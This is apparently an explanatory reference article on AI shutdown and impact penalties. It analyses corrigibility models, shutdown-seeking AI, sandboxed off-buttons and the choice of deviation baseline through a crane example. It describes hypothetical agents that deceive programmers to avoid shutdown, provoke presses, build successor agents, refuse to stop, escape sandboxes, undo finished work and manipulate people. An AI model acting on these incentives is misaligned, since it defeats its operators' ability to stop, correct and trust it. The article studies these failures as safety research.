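# Impact penalties as a definition of safe AI shutdown

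## What is a safe shutdown, and why is "be switched off" not enough?

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to build a capable AI system that switches off when its operators ask it to. Much of the discussion concerns resistance, since a system with a goal can usually achieve more of it by staying on. But how the system stops also matters. An AI system that runs machines, moves money or writes to other people's computers will often be in the middle of a task when the request comes. Halting immediately can do harm, because a half-finished task is sometimes more dangerous than a finished one. But if the system cleans up first, it keeps acting after its operators have told it to stop, and they may have had good reason to distrust what it does.

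An impact penalty is one way to decide which last actions the system may take before it stops. The penalty is a number that grows with how much the system changes the world. The designer subtracts it from the system's reward, the score the system acts to maximize. This is attractive for shutdown because "stop, and change as little as possible while stopping" appears to need no list of the things people care about. Operators most need a working off switch when they have got such a list wrong, and the switch would still work then if the size of changes alone could define a safe stop.

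### The shutdown button

Much of the theory goes back to a small model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers correct it, including when they switch it off.

The model has three time steps. First, an agent (any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) takes an action. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U, a formula that scores every possible course of events.

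The programmers put U together from two parts. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to do. They don't fully trust it, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility, U_S, scores outcomes by how well the agent shuts down. U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues want the combination to meet five conditions:

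1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

Their simplest U_S gives a high constant, c_high, if the agent's last action counts as a shutdown and a lower constant if it doesn't. Even here, c_high has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on, and the chance that the button is pressed is one half. By deceiving the programmers, it could cut that chance to one tenth, but it would lose 1 unit, only if it stayed on. With c_high at 2, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and deception 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives. With c_high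 at 20, honesty is worth 15, but the agent can expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 if it does something alarming that raises the chance of a press to nine tenths, again losing 1 unit only if it stays on. With c_high at 10, the most the agent could have got by carrying on, it gains from neither trick. Soares and colleagues prove that any such deception becomes worthwhile if c_high is low enough, and any such provocation if it is high enough. Much of their paper is about a correction term that keeps the two sides equal as the agent's prospects change, so that the agent is indifferent to the button.

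All this work on switching from U_N to U_S assumes that the programmers already have a U_S. Soares and colleagues call that assumption "unrealistic" in a footnote, because defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in its own right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the co-authors, later separated the two problems in *Shutdown problem* (2016). The first is to find a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk". The second is to build an agent that switches to this function when a button is pressed and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Impact penalties are a candidate solution to only the first problem.

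The last pages of *Corrigibility* show how hard the first job is. An agent that runs on a single computer and has barely touched the outside world can save itself to disk and cut the power. But if it has begun to put up a building, letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, and taking apart the unfinished building would require some part of it to stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues add that any shutdown rule that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials looks open to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a solution that meets the letter of a goal but violates its spirit.

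### A beam over scaffolding

To make the building site example precise enough to calculate with, suppose a site-control agent runs the cranes. When the stop request arrives, one crane is holding a steel beam over scaffolding, and the beam will fall if the agent stops sending commands. The agent has three possible plans.

- Plan H: switch off at once. The beam falls on the scaffolding.
- Plan L: lower the beam to the ground in three steps, then switch off.
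- Plan D: dismantle everything built since the agent's activation, which takes 200 steps, then switch off.

H is a halt: the agent stops acting immediately, whatever is under way. L is a wind-down, a limited set of actions between the stop request and switching off that leaves things safe. D is an abort, a wind-down that also cancels the continuing effects of what the agent has already started, and here it goes as far as an abort can go. (In the stock example, from Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans*, nanomachines that an AI has built to paint a car destroy themselves on the order to abort.)

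Nearly everyone would want L, but it is hard to say why in terms that an agent can compute. "Stop acting" picks out H, and "leave no trace" comes close to picking out D. The simple U_S with its two constants also fails to pick out L. If all three plans count as shutdowns, all three earn c_high, and if only an immediate power-off counts, the agent drops the beam.

Recent experiments test whether models stop, but not how well they stop. In the 63,000 tests that Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran in *ShutdownMod*, a model succeeded if it simply issued the command to terminate, and a request for delay counted as non-compliance even if the model explained that it still had a finished piece of work to submit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) proposes that in circumstances C the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent such requests, and that it should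 otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad focuses on circumstances where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. H looks much better there than on an ordinary building site, because three more steps from such an agent could do far more harm than the loss of some scaffolding.

### Indifference and certainty

If U_S gave all outcomes equal utility once someone pressed the button, the agent would have no reason to switch off, because H, L, D and carrying on with the building would all tie. According to Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in a wiki that covered AI alignment, such an agent's behaviour is undefined under most forms of analysis. Its internal systems would continue under their own inertia, and the result might well be coherent and harmful. So U_S has to identify harmless behaviour.

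The natural repair, rewarding the agent for being off, does not make shutdown safe. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent is off and stays off, and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability of staying off, which never quite reaches 1 because somebody might restart the machine, or a backup might start running in some unlikely situation. An agent that is 99.999 per cent sure of staying off can still gain by raising that to 99.9999 per cent, and its utility function ignores any harm this does to others. Arbital describes an extreme case in which the agent first builds a second agent, which assimilates all the matter in the universe to make absolutely certain that the original is never switched on again.

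A reader of the entry suggested a ceiling on the objective. The agent would aim for a chance above 99.999 per cent of running a routine that cuts the power. It would gain nothing by raising the chance further, which removes the pressure to assimilate the universe. The reader noted one gap, that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before running the routine. Another gap is that H passes this test perfectly, because the ceiling limits how hard the agent works at being off but does not constrain what happens to the beam.

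Arbital also sets a standard for any serious candidate. The utility function has to produce "just switch yourself off and do nothing else" in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if given a paperclip utility function instead. Harmless behavior alone is too weak a test, because a rock would pass it. The function should also be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent would shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome with a single action. This is a severe requirement, because the designer can't rely on the agent's current inability to do anything very terrible as it shuts down.

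### Shutdown as the only goal

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson think this worry about extremes is overdone. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they propose AIs whose single final goal is their own shutdown. To get useful work from such an AI, its makers put obstacles between it and the off switch and remove them when it completes a task. For example, they might keep the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the AI becomes good enough at hacking to break the lock, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire that shuts the AI down when it gains a dangerous new ability.

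Part of their case is that shutdown is an easy goal to state, whereas human flourishing is hard to put into words, let alone into a reward function. They would define shutdown as the AI bringing its own use of computing power below some threshold. They also hold that shutdown is not an intrinsically dangerous goal, since an AI that has shut down no longer acts.

Their argument about extreme measures deserves a fair hearing. They call it "entrenchment" when an agent, like the universe-assimilating one, keeps guarding against failure after it has probably succeeded. In their analysis, this happens when three conditions hold: the agent maximises expected utility, it never gives any contingent event a probability of exactly zero, and it gets its utility from at least reaching the goal, so overshooting doesn't reduce its utility. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can meet all three conditions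 and go on counting and making paperclips forever. They say shutdown is different because an agent that has shut down can't do anything further. They add that shutdown is hard to be wrong about, since an agent that is still thinking can hardly believe it has ceased to exist, though it could falsely believe it has made a thousand paperclips.

This shows that entrenchment won't come after the shutdown, but it may still come before. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that fears it will get only one attempt and therefore disempowers humanity first. They reply that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, because people may block the AI if it tries anything so drastic. That reply depends on how strong people are relative to the AI, and it works best for an AI that wants to be off once. An AI that wants a temporary shutdown and has another goal to return to has reason to set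 up defences against permanent deletion before it shuts down. If the goal is to be off for good, the remote chance of a restart matters again. Their footnotes list other ways the goal could go wrong: an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population, and one that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none was left.

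Another danger, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the AI will misbehave to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the makers can then change the environment and try again, or use a slow shutdown that first takes away most of the AI's computing power, so that misbehaviour is no longer the quickest way to the goal. When they posted a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* online for comment, one reader worried that the AI would have reason to do great harm, because that would get it switched off fastest. Another wrote that the proposal "still doesn't solve impact regularization", meaning that it leaves the problem of side effects unsolved.

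The second comment applies to the crane. Under plan H, the site-control agent's use of computing power falls below the threshold at once, which counts as complete success under the definition in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. The agent does nothing more after it shuts down, but the beam can still cause harm. The definition is easy to state because it refers only to the agent's own processors, and all the danger on the site is outside them. This may be acceptable for a tripwire, since people want an AI that has just acquired a dangerous ability switched off almost regardless of the consequences. But as a general account of safe stopping, the definition covers only whether the agent halts.

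### "Gracefully and quickly"

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants a sufficiently powerful AI to shut itself down "gracefully and quickly", without much influence on the world. He proposes putting the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so an AI with any ability that would worry its makers should be able to escape it and reach a simple, fast and reliable off button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the makers can build it. An AI with no worrying abilities stays in the inner sandbox and works on a secondary goal, such as being helpful.

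The makers give the AI several ways out, each tied to a particular danger. If they fear unrestricted internet access, they publish a web page, tell the AI about it, and release or shut down the AI as soon as anyone visits the page. If they fear skilled manipulation of people, they set puzzles that require reasoning about other minds but are easier than manipulating someone.

Conitzer argues that neither pressing the button nor being off is a safe goal by itself. An AI whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then press it many more times to be sure. An AI whose goal is to be off may choose some other route, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests a compound goal as a compromise, to press the button and thereby shut down. This rules out blowing up the world as a means of shutdown, but Conitzer notes that the AI might still first create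 other systems to check that the button has worked, or rearrange the world to make success more likely. The paper also sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerously capable AI under this scheme, but the proof assumes good shutdown behaviour instead of deriving it, since one of its assumptions is that an AI able to leave the inner sandbox will leave immediately and press the button.

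Conitzer sees impact research, which aims to minimise changes to the environment or keep them reversible, as complementary to the sandboxes because it may help ensure that the AI presses the button and does nothing else. He adds in the conclusion that a better specification of what it means to affect the world as little as possible would directly improve the proposal.

For an AI in a sandbox that only exchanges text with people, "press the button and do nothing else" is probably a good description of a graceful stop, since there is no load hanging in the air. On the building site, the same words describe plan H. There, H better fits "quickly" and L better fits "gracefully", and Conitzer doesn't say how to weigh the two against each other, which an impact penalty is supposed to do.

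### Reward minus change

The penalty comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the world is in some state s, which on the site would include the position of the beam, the condition of the scaffolding and whether the agent is on. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. One of the available actions is normally a no-op, doing nothing for one step. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function R(s) assigns each state a number, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

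In that total, later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. Discounting alone is enough to make the agent choose a bad plan. If the agent gets a reward of 1 when it switches off and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.99, plan H earns 1, plan L earns 0.99³, or about 0.970, and plan D earns 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The agent therefore drops the beam, as it would for any γ below 1. Without discounting, all three plans earn the same.

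So the reward needs a second term. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals in the literature. Slightly simplified, it reads:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, baseline)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline is the state that some default or safe course of action would have led to, and the deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and that baseline. The number λ, which is zero or larger, sets how heavily deviation counts against reward. If λ is zero, the agent ignores its side effects, and if λ is very high, the agent will do almost nothing.

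Lindner and colleagues connect distance from a baseline to safety by splitting what a designer wants into the task and everything else. The task is comparatively easy to write down, because it is what the designer has in mind. The rest includes everything that should stay as it is, which nobody can list in full. They borrow an observation from Rohin Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves. If that is so, a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the missing list. The premise fits a tidy living room better than a building site where a beam is being lifted. Nobody arranged for the beam to stay where it is, and none of the three plans leaves everything as it was at the moment of the stop request.

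The larger hope behind impact penalties is that the size of an effect is easier to define than its badness. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) gives the example of an agent that has to fill a cauldron and does so with a self-replicating robot, which goes on to flood inhabited areas. One remedy is to teach the agent that flooding inhabited areas is bad. The other is to have it avoid needlessly large effects of every kind. The theory behind the second remedy is that "bad impact" is a highly detailed category that can't be defined without knowing what people care about, while "big impact" may be simpler and easier to identify. An agent that avoids big impacts, or checks them with its user, also avoids the big bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) similarly aims for a powerful AI that does not modify the world extensively,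 even if someone gives it a simple or dangerous goal.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano preferred not to start with a definition. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, he wrote that he would rather have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections. This approach relies on human judgement from the start, which a penalty on the size of an agent's impact was meant to avoid.

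Both Yudkowsky and Arbital treat the shutdown utility function as a special case of low impact. In the notation above, U_S after a stop request is R_spec minus λ times the deviation, where R_spec is 1 for switching off. The reward for switching off is necessary because an agent that minimised deviation alone might never switch off. It could keep sending commands to hold the beam in the air indefinitely, which on some measures changes less than lowering it.

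In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deception to an agent's ordinary goal, because the agent would then search for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The objection is weaker here because U_N no longer counts after the stop request, so the penalty competes only with the modest reward for switching off. But a capable agent will still look for whatever course of action makes d smallest, and if the formula misses something that matters, the agent may choose an action that exploits the omission. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an agent trying as hard as possible to drive its impact towards zero might, for example, freeze everything within reach or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what has changed.

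We can state exactly what the penalty must do on the building site using I_H, I_L and I_D, the total discounted deviations under the three plans. These totals must include states after the agent has switched off, because under plan H the beam lands when the agent is no longer running. With γ = 0.99, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Steps before switching off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H, halt | 0 | 1 − λ · I_H |
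| L, lower the beam | 3 | 0.970 − λ · I_L |
| D, dismantle | 200 | 0.134 − λ · I_D |

L beats H if λ · (I_H − I_L) is greater than 0.030. This is easy to satisfy if the measure rates a beam on the scaffolding as more of a change than a beam on the ground. L beats D if λ · (I_L − I_D) is less than 0.836. This holds automatically if dismantling the site counts as the larger change. If it counts as the smaller change, because it brings the site closer to how it was before the agent arrived, a large enough λ will always make the agent take the building down. Raising the penalty is therefore not cautious in itself. To meet the omni-safe standard, L would also have to beat every other available plan, including leaving the beam hanging forever.

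None of this can be calculated until someone chooses the baseline, and a choice that looks harmless can give the wrong result. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the stop request onwards. The beam falls in that baseline too, so plan H counts as no change at all.

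## What should the effects of stopping be compared with?

Inaction from the stop request onwards is only one possible baseline, and the choice of baseline changes how the site-control agent stops. Five candidates cover most of what researchers have proposed:

- State before activation: the site as it was when somebody first switched the agent on.
- Never activated: the site as it would be by now if nobody had ever switched the agent on. This can differ from the state before activation, because people and the weather would have gone on changing the site in the meantime.
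- State at the request: the site at the moment the stop request arrives, with the beam in the air.
- Stepwise inaction: whatever would follow if the agent did nothing at the present step. The comparison starts afresh at every step, from the state the agent has reached by then.
- Prescribed safe policy: whatever would follow if the agent carried out a procedure that experts wrote beforehand, such as "lower any load, then switch off".

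*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that a baseline implies an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Comparing with the starting state assumes that things were in good order when the agent arrived. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted assumes that the processes already under way would have put things in order. Stepwise inaction assumes that other people and processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent has done so far, which in the building-site example would require somebody to catch the beam.

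### Scoring the three plans

A crude deviation measure is enough to compare the candidates. It counts the objects that end up in a different place than in the baseline. The beam is one object. The scaffolding, which people put up before the agent arrived, has ten poles. Since its activation, the agent has added a hundred parts to the building. Before activation the beam lay on the ground, and plans L and D both put it back there. Nobody else has changed anything. The counts below are this reference's own illustrative calculation. In the stepwise rows, each count is the total over all the plan's steps.

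| Baseline | H, halt | L, lower the beam | D, dismantle | Smallest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before activation | 111 | 100 | 0 | D |
| Never activated | 111 | 100 | 0 | D |
| State at the request | 11 | 1 | 101 | L |
| Stepwise inaction, counting all differences | 0 | 11 | 111 | H |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 0 | 0 | 100 | H and L tie |
| Prescribed safe policy (lower, then switch off) | 11 | 0 | 100 | L |

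These counts can replace I_H, I_L and I_D in the earlier scores, which were 1 − λI_H, 0.970 − λI_L and 0.134 − λI_D. If deviation is measured from the state before activation, plan L scores highest only when λ is between about 0.003 and 0.008. With a smaller λ the agent drops the beam, and with a larger one it takes down the building.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn about narrow ranges of this kind. A designer might start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing and then reduce it gradually, but the agent could still go from inaction to dangerous behaviour in a single step. They add that in some cases no setting may be safe.

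### The world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein chose the never-activated baseline and defined it precisely. In their set-up, the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. Since ¬X has a probability above zero, the AI can work out what the world would probably be like given ¬X. Its penalty grows with the difference between that world and the world given X. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active, because otherwise its mere existence would make the two worlds differ.

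*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why a world in which the agent had done nothing can be a better baseline than the starting state. One experiment trained simple agents in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. This is called interference, where the agent prevents a change that somebody else would have caused. Those agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was a world in which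 the agent had done nothing from the start, the person ate the sushi in the baseline too, and the agents left it alone.

That baseline failed in another grid world, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. Cancelling an earlier effect to reduce the measured impact is called offsetting. Two of the versions that avoided offsetting penalised only irreversible losses, so taking the vase off incurred no penalty because the agent could always put it back.

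The half-built building is in the same position as the rescued vase. While the agent is still working, its ordinary reward can protect what it has achieved. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, so that it would lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would save in penalties. A stop request removes that protection, because the agent no longer pursues U_N. So the incentive to undo good work is strongest just after the operators ask the agent to stop.

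This gets worse as the work gets older. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Plan D still scores 0 even if tenants have moved into the lower floors.

The never-activated baseline also depends on a guess about what people would have done instead. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if their signal failed to arrive, the designers would probably try to switch the AI on again. On the site, the contractor might have hired a human crew. If that crew would have added the same hundred parts by now, the baseline contains the building, and the counts become 11 for H, 0 for L and 100 for D. The agent's decision whether to demolish the building would then depend on whether it thinks the contractor would have hired a crew.

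### Doing nothing is always optimal

Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to get rid of offsetting. Under the never-acted baseline, an agent that has rescued a vase incurs a penalty at every step while the vase stays whole. Stepwise inaction instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent incurs the penalty once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. In the 2018 grid world, all eight versions of the penalty behaved well with this baseline. Another advantage, Turner and colleagues write, is that it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

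During ordinary work this is harmless, because the task reward gives the agent a reason to act. After a stop request it settles the matter in favour of plan H, and the proof is short. Write ∅ for the no-op, and d(s, a) for the distance between what follows from action a in state s and what follows from ∅ in the same state. All the proof needs is that d is never negative and that it is zero when the two outcomes are the same. Once the task reward is gone, the agent's total is

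−λ · [d(s₀, a₀) + γ · d(s₁, a₁) + γ² · d(s₂, a₂) + …]

If the agent chooses ∅ at every step, each term compares an outcome with itself, so the total is 0. Under any other policy, every term is zero or larger and is subtracted, so the total is 0 or less. No policy does better than inaction, whatever the values of λ and γ, the deviation measure or the environment.

U_S adds a reward for switching off, and discounting makes that reward largest if the agent switches off at once. Plan H is therefore optimal, as long as switching off changes the world no more than a no-op does. The 2018 paper satisfies this condition by defining the no-op as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The comparison is less simple under attainable utility preservation, because it measures what the agent itself could still achieve, and an agent that is off can achieve nothing.

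The details of the measure affect only how badly plan L does. If the measure counts all differences, the agent is penalised 11 for saving the scaffolding, because lowering the beam makes a difference to the beam and to ten poles that would otherwise have come down. If the measure counts only losses, H and L tie at zero, and discounting breaks the tie in favour of H, by 1 to 0.970. The proof would not cover a measure that could take negative values, rewarding the agent for leaving the site better than inaction would. But the agent would then have a reason to keep making improvements after the stop request.

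Krakovna and colleagues proved a closely related result in 2020 and presented it as a guarantee of good behaviour. By their definition, an agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Suppose reaching the goal of one such task would take n steps from the agent's present state, and n′ steps from the state the baseline policy would have reached. The agent earns γ raised to the larger of n and n′. It can't earn more than γ to the power n′, and it earns exactly that by following the baseline policy. So in an environment without randomness there is no interference incentive.

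If the starting point is the stop request and the baseline policy is to do nothing, the theorem states that the agent can do no better than halt. Freedom from interference and the instant halt are then the same property, so a designer can't have one without the other.

Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that their baseline policy represents what happens by default and need not be safe. They reason that if the default turns out badly, the agent didn't cause that outcome, so it isn't one of the agent's side effects. This is convincing for the person eating sushi, but much less so for a beam that hangs over the scaffolding because the agent lifted it there.

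Randomness weakens the guarantee without making the halt any safer. In their example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself when it doesn't. This requires comparing the agent's effects with a baseline that has the same random outcomes. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

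Inaction is well known to be a dangerous baseline for tasks that need continuous control. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Going back to the initial state may not help, because the car may already have been moving when the agent took over from a person. In the 2018 paper's example, a no-op at almost any moment on a winding road leads to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. On the building site, the poles under the beam are lost in the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty however it wrecks them.

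*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that an agent can defeat every impact measure with a stepwise inaction baseline by building a second agent. Once the second agent exists, the baseline includes its actions, so the first agent could halt without penalty and leave the second one working.

A related post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, argues that stepwise inaction can make an agent's preferences conflict with those of its later self, so that it would give up reward now to restrict its later choices. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the conflict to penalties that involve optimising over the agent's possible policies, not to resetting the baseline at every step. Such an agent might restrict its later choices before any stop request arrives, and there is no particular reason to expect those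 restrictions to make the stop safer.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

Stepwise inaction does penalize the agent for the falling beam, but at the wrong time. The simplest form of this baseline misses delayed effects altogether. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent incurs no penalty. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent runs one rollout from the state after its action and another from the state after a no-op, and compares the two futures.

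Krakovna and colleagues show with a small example why this isn't enough. An agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't change that penalty. Once the door is open, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

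Lifting the beam is like opening the door. The agent incurs the penalty when the crane picks the beam up, because the beam crashes onto the scaffolding in a rollout from the new state. When the stop request comes, the crash is already the default outcome, so dropping the beam adds no further penalty.

Changing the rollouts doesn't help either. Lindner and colleagues object that inaction rollouts model an agent that jumps as unable to plan its landing, and they suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. Lifting a beam would then look harmless because the simulated agent goes on to put it where it belongs, but a stop request prevents the real agent from doing so.

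Restarting the baseline at every step removes the agent's incentive to offset its effects, even when offsetting would be useful, as with closing the door or lowering the beam. Running the baseline from the beginning keeps that incentive, but also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second option, and use the task reward to protect whatever the task was meant to achieve.

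Lindner and colleagues object to this for three reasons. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of what it has achieved. Many tasks have no final state to reward, because the rewards accumulate along the way. And an agent that goes on collecting reward for a finished task has a new reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that permits desirable offsetting and rules out the undesirable kind.

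Three ideas go some way towards one, and all of them do better on the crane than the pure versions.

Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a whole policy for a window of the next τ steps and compares it with inaction from the start of that window. The agent can then offset its effects only within the window, where people often want it to. If the window opened just before the crane picked up the beam, the baseline has the beam on the ground and the building in place, and plan L scores 0. With a shorter window, the beam is already in the air at the start, and the agent drops it. With a longer one, recent building work starts to count as a deviation. The window should be as long as the operation in progress, and someone who knows about cranes would have to supply that length.

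The never-acted baseline could restart each time the agent receives a task reward. If the agent is rewarded for each completed floor of a building, finished floors become part of the baseline and the agent has an incentive to undo only its latest unfinished work. That is a sensible result for a building site. But the rewards come from U_N, and the operators may have asked the agent to stop because U_N was wrong. The penalty would then discourage the agent from undoing whatever U_N had mistakenly rewarded.

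*Causal graphs.* Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph, finding everything that follows from the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo it. The agent could then offset anything that was merely a means to the goal. The beam in the air is a means, and people being able to live in the building is a consequence. However, the method requires a task with a definite goal state, and they leave open how to extend it to other tasks. Even when there is a definite goal state, a stop request in mid-task is hard to handle, because the agent hasn't reached the goal yet and a half-built wall is hard to classify as a means or a consequence.

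### Holding the site still

Of the baselines in the table that don't specify the answer in advance, only the state at the time of the request favours plan L. Measured against that state, the fallen beam and ten displaced poles count as 11 changes and the lowered beam as 1, and the agent gets no credit for taking down the building. This baseline also has the defect shown in the sushi experiment, because every later change counts against the agent, whoever makes it.

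Suppose that plumbers are due on the site after the stop request and will lay five lengths of pipe. This adds 5 to the deviation of every plan that lets them in. The agent could avoid this by locking the gate after it lowers the beam. Locking the gate takes one more step, which reduces discounted reward by about 0.010, so it is worthwhile once λ is above about 0.002. But the agent lowers the beam only if λ is above about 0.003. With these numbers, any penalty large enough to make the agent save the scaffolding also makes it lock out the plumbers.

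The agent can also refuse to stop and hold the beam in the air forever, which produces no deviation and scores 0. Plan L scores 0.970 − λ, so once λ exceeds 0.970, the agent scores higher by keeping the crane powered and staying on. The problem is worse if the deviation measure also covers the agent's own abilities, because the agent is running at the time of the request and switching off would count as a deviation.

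These are mild cases of a stasis incentive, a reason to hold the world still. The agent can reduce the deviation by preventing rust, wind damage and deliveries, and it can prevent more of them if it stays on or leaves machinery behind to do the work. The never-activated baseline creates a similar incentive to keep the world on the course the agent predicts it would have followed if the agent had never been turned on. A powerful agent might, for instance, manipulate people into doing what they would have done if they had never dealt with it. Once the task reward has gone, stepwise inaction does not create this incentive, by the proof above, but it also does not penalize the agent for dropping the beam.

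### Chaotic effects

All these calculations assume that the agent's effects stay on the site, but small causes can have very large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many trivial things could have swung such a vote.

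Their answer is to compare probabilities, and to do so over coarse features of the world. The designer picks a huge number of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values these variables take in world w, one version of the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

If an AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the election, it assigns about the same probability to Alice winning with or without the breakfast, so R stays small. Taking over the world would predictably change so many of the variables that R would be large.

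Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Chaotic changes still affect coarse features, such as the weather. The better an agent predicts, the more of its accidental effects it foresees, and the larger its penalty becomes. Making it a worse predictor would be self-defeating, because it has to predict harmful consequences to avoid them. They expect an agent in chaotic surroundings to do nothing. If the designer lowers λ until it acts, they expect that the penalty won't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. They suggest averaging over all disturbances that don't come from the agent, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

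Chaos makes the existing biases worse at a stop request. Three steps of crane movement stir the air and may eventually alter the weather across a continent. Under stepwise inaction, plan L's deviation could be enormous, while plan H's stays at exactly zero. If the baseline is instead the state at the request, the weather will deviate from it whatever the agent does. If the measure has an upper limit, every plan may reach it, and the penalty would then be the same for lowering the beam as for dropping it. A sufficiently capable agent could also bring the weather under control.

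### Safe policies written in advance

Plan L has a deviation of 0 from the prescribed safe policy because whoever wrote the policy had already chosen plan L. The penalty still discourages the agent from adding other actions, such as dismantling the building. But the penalty was supposed to define a safe stop, and here the procedure defines it. A procedure for loads also doesn't cover half-poured concrete. Lindner and colleagues recommend expert policies for tasks that need continuous control, though they warn that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

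More recent proposals still face the trade-off. They either keep stepwise inaction or require someone to specify the safe action in advance. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps stepwise inaction, partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. It also counts only negative changes, and under these two choices H and L tie.

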